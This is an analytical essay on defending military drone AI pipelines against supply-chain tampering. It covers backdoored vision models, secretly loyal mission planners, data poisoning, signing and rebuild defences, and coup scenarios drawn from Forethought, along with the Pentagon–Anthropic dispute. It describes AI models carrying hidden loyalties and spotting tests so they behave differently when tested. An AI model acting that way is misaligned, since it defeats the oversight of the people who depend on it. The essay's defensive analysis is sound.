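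Even with a short list of principals, testers still have to guess when the loyalty will show. Trying 25 principals in 1,000 situations, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 500,000 trials. Lamerton and Roger consider such exhaustive searches too expensive even for fairly modest lists and recommend starting with the most likely combinations. Monitoring employees' conversations won't help if the attacker is an executive who can turn the monitoring off.

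### A vision model and a mission planner

The drone's vision model is the easier of the two to corrupt to useful effect. The attacker only needs it to make one mistake when it sees a trigger, which takes no understanding of politics. If the drones had been trained to ignore vehicles marked with a certain symbol, an enemy could paint that symbol on its own vehicles and drive past the drones. This would protect the vehicles but would not give the enemy command of the drones. Command would require the trigger to also change where the drones flew, which pilots would be more likely to notice than a missed truck.

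The vision model is also the easier one to inspect. It has to fit on the drone's chip, so it is probably small enough for the TrojAI methods to have a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor. The manufacturer can compare it with models from previous months, although this may fail if they all inherited the same backdoor from one checkpoint. Engineers can also search for patches that change the model's answers and test them on real vehicles. Any weakness they find is worth fixing, whether or not someone planted it.

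Now suppose the force also uses a language model to plan missions, assigning the 2,000 drones to routes and targets based on intelligence reports and orders. This model could serve a principal in many more ways, because it can identify the people in the reports and its plans affect the whole fleet. If it were loyal to a general who was preparing a coup, it could send patrols elsewhere whenever the general's troops moved. Each plan might have a sensible explanation, and only someone who compared hundreds of them would notice the pattern.

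Testers could look for such a pattern by giving the planner pairs of situations that differ only in whose troops are on the road. Suppose in 500 pairs the planner leaves the road unwatched 150 times for the general's troops and 50 times for another commander's. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test would not reveal the loyalty if the testers left out a trigger it needed, or if the planner detected the test and treated both commanders' troops alike.

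The force can replace the planner quickly because it runs on a few servers instead of 2,000 aircraft. Staff can read its plans and any reasoning it writes down, and a model from another developer can review them. But if the planner produces 2,000 assignments before each operation, tired staff may approve them without much thought. If the force also let the planner choose the footage for training next month's vision model, an attacker who had corrupted only the planner could influence the vision model too.

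## Defences and what each would have stopped

Testers can miss hidden behaviour in a finished model, so a drone force also needs some assurance that nobody tampered with the model before it arrived. Software companies have developed many checks for tampering, most of which compare two things that should match. These checks fail when nobody makes the comparison or when the attacker has corrupted both things.

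### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds let outsiders check a program by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. The definition in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) covers dependencies as well as source code, so outsiders need the same versions of both.

An independent rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. In the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), David Wheeler, who devised diverse double-compiling, called independently verified builds the only strong countermeasure he knew of. The usual advice to install signed software and keep it up to date did not help, because the corrupted version was validly signed and was the latest update.

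SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes applying the same check with three parallel builds. A SolarWinds information sheet says no single employee has access to all three environments, but corrupting all three may be easier than that suggests. The SLSA specification warns that if several builders run the same software, one flaw in it could let an attacker into all of them. Customers also cannot verify the comparison themselves, because they would need the source code to rebuild the program.

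Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point out that such builds do not help if they start from a corrupted release archive. Anyone rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have got the same backdoored library. Linux distributions could instead build from the public repository, which lacked the script that activated the backdoor, but few did. Of about 61 Debian packages that internet servers commonly depend on, Lins and colleagues found only 10 that used the archive generated automatically from the repository. For nine others, they could not tell exactly where the code had come from.

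*Build Code is Still Code* presents Foreman, a tool that checks which files each stage of a build reads. The researchers gave it a rule that XZ's compiling stage should not touch the folder of test files. Its two warnings identified exactly the two files that held the malicious code. The rule is simple and sensible, but the researchers wrote it after the attack, and a future attacker could hide code in a file that the compiler is supposed to read.

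### Provenance records

A provenance record is most useful when the receiving computer checks it automatically and rejects anything unexpected. SLSA defines three levels of assurance for builds:

- Level 1: a record exists, but anyone could forge it.
- Level 2: a hosted build service writes and signs the record, which reveals changes made after the build.
- Level 3: the service also prevents one build from influencing another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own scripts, which protects against tampering during the build.

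The SolarWinds intruders controlled the build server, so they could probably have obtained a normal-looking record at the first two levels. Level 3 would have made their work harder. The specification describes forging a record at this level as beyond most adversaries, but the intruders worked for a major intelligence service.

A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole chain of steps. A project's owner names who may perform each step, and whoever performs it signs a record of its inputs and outputs. At the drone manufacturer, the training team might sign a record that it produced weights with hash A, and the compression team might sign one that it turned those weights into a file with hash B. If the compression team's record listed an input with hash C instead, a checker would know that somebody had swapped the file between the two teams.

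These records do not show that the inputs were harmless. An accurate record for XZ would have listed Jia Tan's archive as the source of Debian's package. SLSA also does not protect customers from a producer who makes malicious software on purpose, and a product's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies.

Accounts of the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM conflict on how the malicious code was published. Cesarano and Monperrus say a legitimate pipeline built and signed it, while PyPI traces the attack to a stolen publishing token. PyPI is more likely to be right, and if it is, the lack of a provenance record would have exposed the malicious versions.

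LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives the pipeline tokens that expire quickly and lets users see whether a release came through the usual process. That would have helped in October, when the intruder used that process, only if the record named the lookalike repository. A program comparing the two repository names would catch the one-hyphen difference, which a person might overlook.

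### Public signing logs

A company may never see the files that a thief signs with its stolen key. A transparency log makes such signatures visible in a public list that people can add to but cannot quietly delete from, because the hash of each state of the list depends on all the earlier entries. Sigstore, a free signing service, keeps such a log for open-source software. It checks who the signer is, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature. If computers refuse any file missing from the log, an attacker has to leave an entry where the key's owner can find it.

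Lins and colleagues suggest that each entry should also identify the exact version of the source code, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare.

A log of updates might have shortened the attack on ASUS, whose servers distributed the altered Live Update program for about five months. The log would have listed a file that ASUS had never planned to release. But someone at ASUS would have had to check the log, and when a user reported a suspicious update, the company told them to run a virus scan.

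An army may not want to publish the dates of its drone updates. It could instead keep a private log and give copies to the manufacturer and an outside auditor, so that none of the three could alter the log unnoticed.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

In August 2008 an intruder used a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux company, to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH. Red Hat believed its key was safe inside special hardware, but its customers' computers had no secure way to stop trusting the files. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) discuss this case in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* and treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

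The Update Framework divides signing among four roles so that an attacker who obtains one key does not control the whole update system. The root keys authorise all the others. The targets keys sign the list of permitted files, and the release keys (now usually called snapshot keys) sign a list showing which versions belong together. The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of what is newest. The table shows what attackers could do if they held enough keys for a role and could also answer the drones' requests for updates.

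| Roles the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until the other signed lists expire |
| Release | Nothing without another role |
| Targets | Nothing without another role |
| Timestamp and release | Hide updates, or offer files from different releases as if they belonged together |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software and appoint new keys |

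The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it must be used often for signing and so is kept on a connected computer, but the framework gives it very little power. The root keys can stay offline for years.

Uptane applies the same roles to cars, and the drone manufacturer could copy it. If the "1001" developers had used such a system and kept the important keys off their servers, the intruders could have withheld new firmware but not replaced it with their own.

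### Requiring several signatures

A role can also require signatures from several people. Suppose the drone manufacturer has five signing keys, each with an independent 5% chance of theft in a given year. If one particular key is enough to release an update, the system fails 5% of the time. If the drones require any three of the five, a thief needs at least three keys:

- Exactly three stolen: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.1128%
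- Exactly four stolen: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0030%
- All five stolen: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, roughly 1/43 of the risk with one key. The system also keeps working if the manufacturer loses two of its keys.

The 5% is invented, and Samuel and colleagues say the real probability is difficult to determine. The assumption that the keys are compromised independently matters more. If there is also a 1% chance that one event exposes all five keys, perhaps because they share a building or a faulty type of hardware, the risk rises nearly tenfold, to about 1.1%. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend storing keys on separate systems with different passwords. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store them together, which makes them about as safe as a single key.

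Requiring three of five signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders did not need to steal any keys. Each signer would have received the finished Orion file, seen that colleagues had approved the source code and that the tests had passed, and signed. If the build is corrupt and all the signers rely on the same approvals and test results, five honest signers are as likely to approve it as one. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developer's internal processes are secure, so their design does not address this problem.

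More signers help against a corrupted build only if they gather evidence separately. For example, three signers could each rebuild Orion from the repository on their own computers and refuse to sign if the hashes differed.

### Trial releases and waiting periods

A trial on a few machines reveals nothing if it ends before a backdoor becomes active, and SUNBURST, the backdoor in Orion, waited 12 to 14 days. Suppose a customer had tried the update on five computers, and each copy of SUNBURST was equally likely to wake at any time in that range:

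| Length of trial | Chance that at least one copy wakes |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% |
| 12 days | 0% |
| 13 days | 97% |
| 14 days | 100% |

Adding computers to a ten-day trial would not have helped, because every copy of SUNBURST would still have been dormant. Even after 14 days, the testers would have had to notice traffic disguised as Orion's own. An attacker who knew how long a force tested its models could also choose a longer delay.

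Some backdoors activate only on particular machines rather than on a set date. The altered ASUS program acted on about 600 computers out of perhaps 500,000. Testing it on five computers chosen at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of including a target, and testing it on 1,000 would have had about a 70% chance.

Customers can also wait to install a new release until other people have used it. PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore any package released in the past three days. This would have protected them in March 2026, when PyPI received the first warning about LiteLLM 79 minutes after the upload and removed the malicious versions 72 minutes later. A three-day wait would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went undetected for 33 days after release, or the Orion backdoor, which lasted 263 days after SolarWinds signed it.

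A waiting period also delays repairs to known security flaws, so two popular updating tools skip it for security fixes. This gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as a security fix. The US military has been ordered to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, which would rule out a wait long enough to have stopped the XZ attack.

Companies can also pin each component to a version they have already checked. Pinning the version number alone left a risk, because someone with a stolen token could have added a new file to an old release on PyPI. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's Seth Larson, who knew of no attack that had added files this way (quoted in Willison, 2026). Recording each file's hash, as a proper lock file does, prevents the substitution even without PyPI's rule.

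### Returning to a trusted version

If a force discovers a corrupted update, it can go back to an earlier one. The drones may not install it, since a good updating program rejects lower version numbers. The manufacturer can solve this by signing the old model again under a higher number.

Choosing the right version is harder. Suppose the manufacturer finds in October that an intruder entered its systems in May. April's model may be the last one it can trust, but that model lacks six months of improvements and security fixes. The intruder could also have altered the program that installs April's model, so a careful manufacturer would keep a copy of the drone's basic software in memory that only a technician with a cable can overwrite.

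### Five attacks compared

The table applies each defence to five attacks, on the generous assumption that the receiving computers enforce the relevant check. None of these defences would have stopped the "1001" intruders from shutting down the group's servers. Nobody has reported altered firmware, so the "1001" column covers a hypothetical case in which the intruders replaced it.

| Defence | XZ Utils | SolarWinds | ASUS | "1001", if the intruders had replaced the firmware | LiteLLM, March and October 2026 |
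|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | No: the release archive was already corrupt | Yes: a clean rebuild would have differed | Yes: the altered file would not have matched a build from ASUS's source | Yes, if the developers compared the files on the server with fresh builds | Yes, if someone rebuilt it from the real repository |
| Provenance records | No: the record would truthfully have named Jia Tan's archive | Doubtful: the intruders controlled the build server | Yes: no approved build produced the altered file | Yes, if a separate computer signed the records | March yes: the upload bypassed the pipeline. October only if the record named the false repository |
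| Public signing log | No: the release would have looked routine | No: the release would have looked routine | Probably, if ASUS watched for unplanned releases | Probably, if the developers watched the log | Too slow: many users installed it within minutes |
| Separate roles and keys | No: Jia Tan had the right to publish | No: the company's own system signed it | Probably, unless the attackers could use every necessary key | Yes, if the keys were not on the servers | March yes: a publishing token would not have been enough. October no: the pipeline could sign |
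| Several signers | Doubtful: the other maintainer trusted Jia Tan | No: honest signers would have approved it | Probably: the attackers would have needed several people's keys | Probably: control of the servers would not have been enough | March yes. October no: the intruder used two engineers' tokens |
| Staged release | Partly: most stable systems had not yet adopted it | Only with a trial of more than 12 days and alert testers | Unlikely: it acted on only about 600 computers | Only if the altered drones misbehaved during the trial | Yes: a three-day wait would have outlasted both attacks |
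| Rollback | Yes, once Freund had found it | Partly: intruders with stolen passwords would have remained | Partly: targets had already received a second program | Slow: staff would have had to reinstall each drone's firmware | Partly: it would not have recovered stolen keys |

The defences work best against attackers who have stolen access, as at ASUS and in the first attack on LiteLLM. They work least well against the XZ and SolarWinds attacks, where the corrupted file came from the people entitled to release it. A drone manufacturer that could afford only two of these defences should probably choose independent rebuilding and separate keys, because those two fail for different reasons.

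### What a signed checkpoint proves

Suppose a manufacturer finishes its drone model for June on 20 May and signs the model's hash that evening. If an intruder replaces the weights on 22 May, the hash no longer matches and the drones reject the file. But if a labeller poisoned the training footage on 10 May, every check passes, because the weights were already corrupted when the manufacturer signed them.

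*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a paper by Google staff (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), similarly lists poisoned data as a separate risk and recommends tracking the provenance of datasets as well as models. It also notes that developers could already sign the models they uploaded to Hugging Face but rarely did, probably because managing the keys was a nuisance.

After release, an operator can regularly compare the running model with the signed hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this through a separate hardware channel and requiring several people to approve each new model. During training there is no fixed hash to compare with, because the weights change at every step. Saving every version soon becomes impractical. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 2 million gigabytes.

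Filtering the data offers only limited protection. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant about 25,000, which is still very few in a collection of billions. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known poisoned documents to check that the filter still catches them. If it doesn't, somebody may have sabotaged it.

A company can combine such checks in a gate that every outside model must pass. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a gate that checks the signed claims about a model's data, code and training environment, scans the files, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet published test results, and they acknowledge that these checks cannot rule out a subtle backdoor.

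### The four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that careful developers can give ordinary software but that current AI systems lack.

Verifiability means that an outsider can confirm that a model is what its producer claims. An outsider can check ordinary software by rebuilding it, but can't check a trained model this way. Anyone who relies on SLSA or in-toto records must still trust whoever signed them.

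Versioning lets an operator identify all the parts of a working system and restore them together. The parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no file records. A small add-on trained for one model may behave unpredictably with its successor, and instructions written for one model may fail with the next. If the drone force returned to April's vision model but kept June's mission planner, it might be running a combination that nobody had tested.

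Ordinary software often crashes when it has a mismatched part, but an AI system tends to keep giving plausible answers. This creates a gap in observability, the ability to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a company whose assistant gets worse during a fortnight in which staff changed its document index, content filter and standing instructions. Its speed and error rate look normal, and staff cannot tell which change was responsible unless each answer is labelled with the component versions that produced it.

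Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no system could list them all. Signed statements about each model's origins would help, though developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep those origins secret.

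A drone manufacturer is better placed than the AI industry as a whole because it controls the fleet's software. It can label each version, record which footage trained which model and save working combinations. That would close much of the last three gaps, at least for the work it does itself. Verifiability is harder because it depends on repeating the training or finding a substitute.

### Repeating or attesting a training run

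Large training runs rarely produce exactly the same result twice, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but a large run spreads its sums over thousands of chips, and the order of addition can change with the timing. A new driver or a different kind of chip can also change the arithmetic.

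Engineers can control the rounding, though this usually slows the computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. Its largest model had 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the largest model in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend dividing the work so that as little as possible depends on trust. Preparing data, compressing a finished model and packaging it can all give the same result every time, so a second party can repeat these stages and compare hashes. They mention two possibilities for the remaining stage, the training itself.

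One defence is to repeat the training run and check whether the two models are statistically alike. This could reveal sabotage that affects many answers. It would probably miss a narrow backdoor, because two drone vision models might agree on 10,000 test pictures and differ only when a truck has the attacker's symbol on its roof.

Attested hardware lets an auditor confirm, without repeating the run, that the approved code ran. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of what it ran. If the statement also included the hash of the data, it would reveal whether an intruder had swapped a folder of pictures during the run. It would not reveal poisoned pictures in a folder that the company had approved, and the auditor would have to trust the chip's maker.

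Neither method exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. The drone manufacturer's monthly training is much smaller, so an outside laboratory might be able to repeat it exactly. Repeating it would not verify the supplier's original checkpoint.

### Legal duties and recent promises

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to most products with software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code into a product, so a hijacked update server would normally qualify. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to list at least their products' main software components, take care in choosing outside components,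 and distribute security updates safely. The act does not require reproducible builds.

It also exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, such as a drone designed only for an army. A quadcopter sold in a European shop is still covered, even if a soldier later buys it.

After the SolarWinds attack, the White House required suppliers of government software to sign a form stating that they followed secure development practices. This was a weak safeguard, since a company could sign honestly without knowing about an intruder in its build system. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to demand, so a supplier may now face different demands from each one. Agencies can still ask for the form or for a list of the software's components.

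Since November 2025, the US military has been phasing in separate cybersecurity requirements for contractors that handle sensitive information. These mainly protect secrets, so a contractor could meet them and still deliver a corrupted model. The defence policy law for 2026 addresses this risk more directly by requiring the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI suppliers, including standards on data poisoning and tampering.

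Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promises implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may be hired before they know what to measure. An audit could make a model harder to corrupt if those standards cover who can change training data or overwrite a checkpoint, and if the auditors test the controls themselves instead of relying on the company's description.

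## Those who hold the pipeline lawfully

Defences against intruders can make the people who lawfully control an update channel more powerful. Suppose that about 40 engineers and administrators at the drone manufacturer could find a way to get an altered model onto the fleet. After the company improves its security, only three people can, and every drone rejects any update they haven't signed. An outsider now has far fewer people to rob or bribe. But if the three misuse their position, none of their colleagues can send a correction, and the soldiers who fly the drones can't install one themselves.

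Weak security has sometimes let users escape a manufacturer's control, as when the developers of the "1001" firmware removed DJI's limits on its drones. If DJI had secured the drones well enough, Russian soldiers would have had to fly them on the company's terms or not at all. Even a sensible precaution can give a key-holder leverage. If a drone fleet's list of trusted keys expires every 60 days, whoever signs the list can cut the fleet off from new AI models by not renewing it.

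### How leaders could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, neither of which existed when the report was written.

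One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey presidential orders can sound proper. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says current US law might allow an army to program its robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

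Another danger is that someone plants a secret loyalty in a model, and Forethought considers company leaders the most likely to do so. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. If each generation passed the loyalty on, the loyalty might be several generations old by the time an army tested a model. So far, researchers have planted only much cruder behaviour.

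A few leaders might also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to plan a coup, break into military systems or design weapons without relying on employees who might object. It would help them hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker AI.

In the drone fleet, these people would enter the pipeline at different points:

| Who | Where they enter | What they could do | Reason they might give |
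|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Training, evaluation and signing | Have AI agents plant a loyalty, or drop the test that would reveal it | Trade secrets or a deadline |
| Head of state | Purchase | Require the mission planner to put presidential orders first | The role of commander-in-chief |
| Senior officers | Release and settings | Skip the trial flights, or change whose orders the drones accept | A military emergency |

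A plotter may not need to control most of the fleet. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers believe everyone else has accepted the new rulers. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have won. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated army could be enough if it was secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In the drone fleet, 10% would be 200 aircraft.

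### Why a coup might fail

A plotter would still need help from many people. Engineers train and test the drone models, and technicians charge and arm the aircraft between flights. Davidson himself describes American soldiers as strongly opposed to breaking the law, and mature democracies very rarely have military coups. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage a coup with today's drones, but the reason will weaken as machines take over more of the work. Many of the helpers wouldn't know what they were helping with. At SolarWinds, honest employees built, signed and shipped the Russian backdoor as part of their normal work.

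Other agencies and companies would also be watching. An intelligence service might notice odd patrol patterns, and a rival developer's model might flag suspicious plans. Forethought replies that auditors may lack the necessary access to a model's internals or training data. Singh's account suggests that even if each agency noticed something, it might wait to see what the others did. Monitoring would be more useful if the agencies had agreed beforehand what evidence would make them act and who would ground the drones.

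Laws and contracts constrain leaders too. The armed forces can refuse to buy a model, and a court can order a minister to stop using one. Recent disputes give some idea of how well these constraints work and how much power a supplier has while a dispute is being settled.

### Leverage without a hidden switch

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it for about a week. Ukraine had recently begun flying American-designed F-16 fighter jets, and its supporters worried that the United States would also stop updating the software in the jets' radar jammers. The jammers need updates because they have to recognise the radar signals they disrupt, and Russia can change those signals.

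An F-16 that stops receiving software updates still flies under its pilot's control, but it gradually becomes more dangerous to fly near Russian air defences. A supplier can therefore put pressure on an army by withholding updates, without tampering or a secret off switch. The pressure works faster the more often the software needs changing, so it would affect a fleet that relied on monthly model updates sooner than one that could fly for years on the same version.

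Buyers can reduce this dependence by getting the right to change the software themselves. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the right to modify military AI systems with or without their participation. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to negotiating such rights. But the right to retrain a model is of limited use to a buyer that lacks the original training data, the computers or the people to do it.

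### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Within five months of that guide, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", in the same strategy in which he demanded new models within 30 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

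The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

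The government argues that a supplier must not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable or alter in wartime. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions.

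According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It says it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and it told the Pentagon it had no objection to the operation in question. In its view, the government punished it for its opinions.

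Hegseth had designated the company under two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and the courts reached different results:

| | Lin's ruling, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
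| Result | Struck down | Upheld by two votes to one |

Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), holding that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but ruled that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion, not the honest enforcement of openly stated terms. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

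On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, with one designation void and the other in force. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

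The courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down an installed model, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new one before using it. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI that remains "trapped in amber". Both points are right. The drone manufacturer might be unable to alter or shut down June's model once it was flying, but could still train July's to refuse certain missions. The force could test July's model and decide to keep June's, but June's would become outdated.

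Testing would easily reveal a restriction the supplier had announced, but it might miss a secret loyalty, which the supplier would never put in a contract. Anthropic's dispute is therefore good evidence of how much an open refusal can matter, but not of hidden control. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

The case also suggests that courts may be too slow to stop a coup, since a minister with the signing keys could change a whole fleet of AI systems in an afternoon. Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. That was 23 days after the formal designation, and the two main rulings took about six months. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while reviewing it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's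 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want judges managing how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict".

### A contested succession

Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. The following hypothetical example applies that question to signing keys. Its conclusions rest on reasoning, not evidence.

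Suppose a president dies on 1 March. The vice-president and the speaker of parliament both claim to be the lawful successor, and the supreme court promises a ruling on 21 March. The force's 2,000 drones receive a signed list of commanders through the update channel and obey only the officers on it. The defence minister supports the vice-president.

If the minister holds the only signing key, the vice-president can get a new list signed by the evening that leaves out the speaker's supporters. The drones accept it because the signature is valid, and they cannot check who is president. If the court then rules for the speaker, the drones keep using that list until the minister signs another or somebody takes the key. The speaker can ask technicians to ground the fleet, but those at the minister's bases may refuse. Both claimants therefore have a reason to win over the minister or seize the key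 before the court rules, especially the one who expects to lose.

Now suppose that the defence ministry, parliament and the supreme court each hold a key, and the drones require two signatures. The ministry supports the vice-president, parliament supports the speaker, and the court won't sign for either before its ruling. Neither claimant can change the list for 20 days.

This deadlock prevents a quick seizure, but it can favour one claimant. The old list stays in force, so if the officers on it support the vice-president, he can use the drones without an update. The law could reduce this advantage by naming a caretaker commander for disputed successions, but both sides would have to accept the caretaker.

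Requiring more signatures makes it harder to push a change through and easier to block one. If a change needs *k* signatures from *n* institutions, then *k* of them acting together can make it, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it:

| Signatures required | Institutions that can make a change | Institutions that can block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
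| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

If all three institutions had to sign, for example, any one of them could block repairs to the fleet. Suppose that on 6 March engineers find a flaw in the drones' radio software that an enemy could use to bring the aircraft down. If parliament suspects that the repair is a trick and the court won't get involved, the fleet remains vulnerable for at least 15 days.

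The force could avoid this by giving its engineers a separate key for urgent repairs. That is reasonable for the radio program, because parliament's own experts could read the change and rebuild the file, but it would be dangerous for the AI models. New weights might correct a fault in the drones' vision and also change whom the drones serve, and the experts couldn't reliably detect the second change. During a dispute, the repair key should therefore work only for ordinary software and for models the fleet has already flown.

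A third option is to let the people who operate the drones refuse updates. Suppose the minister has the only key, but each of the ten bases has 200 drones and can decline the new list. If six bases install it and four refuse, the vice-president's officers command 1,200 drones and the old commanders keep 800. The vice-president has to persuade ten base commanders instead of one minister, which restores some of the check that soldiers have always provided. But the split also leaves the country with two armed fleets under rival commanders. The four bases may go on refusing every update, including the radio repair, because they no longer trust the minister's signature.

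The drones could instead ground themselves whenever somebody disputed the chain of command. But if one base had secretly disabled this rule, its 200 drones could act while the other 1,800 stayed on the ground. This would be the situation Davidson describes, with a loyal 10% and an inactive majority. An enemy could also ground the fleet by inventing a dispute.

The best arrangement is probably to require two of three institutions to approve a change of command, let bases delay an update for a few days, and keep a key that can sign only repairs. It would still fail if two of the institutions conspired. It also depends on a clear law of succession, which no signing system can replace.

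### Dividing control before a crisis

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Splitting the drone fleet equally among three suppliers would stop one corrupt executive from controlling all of it. But each supplier would still provide the models for about 667 drones, more than three times Davidson's 10%. Keeping every supplier below 10% would take at least 11 suppliers, which no force is likely to manage. Having three suppliers would help much more if the rest of the fleet, and the people in charge of it, were prepared to stop the corrupt executive's third.

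Using several suppliers also takes more money and time. The force has to test three models each month instead of one, train its staff on all of them, and make sure that the models recognise one another's aircraft. Competition protects a government from its suppliers, but it also gives the government more power as a buyer, which makes a supplier's refusal a weaker check on it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and that they had never raised its concerns. A general planning a coup could similarly choose the supplier that asked the fewest questions.

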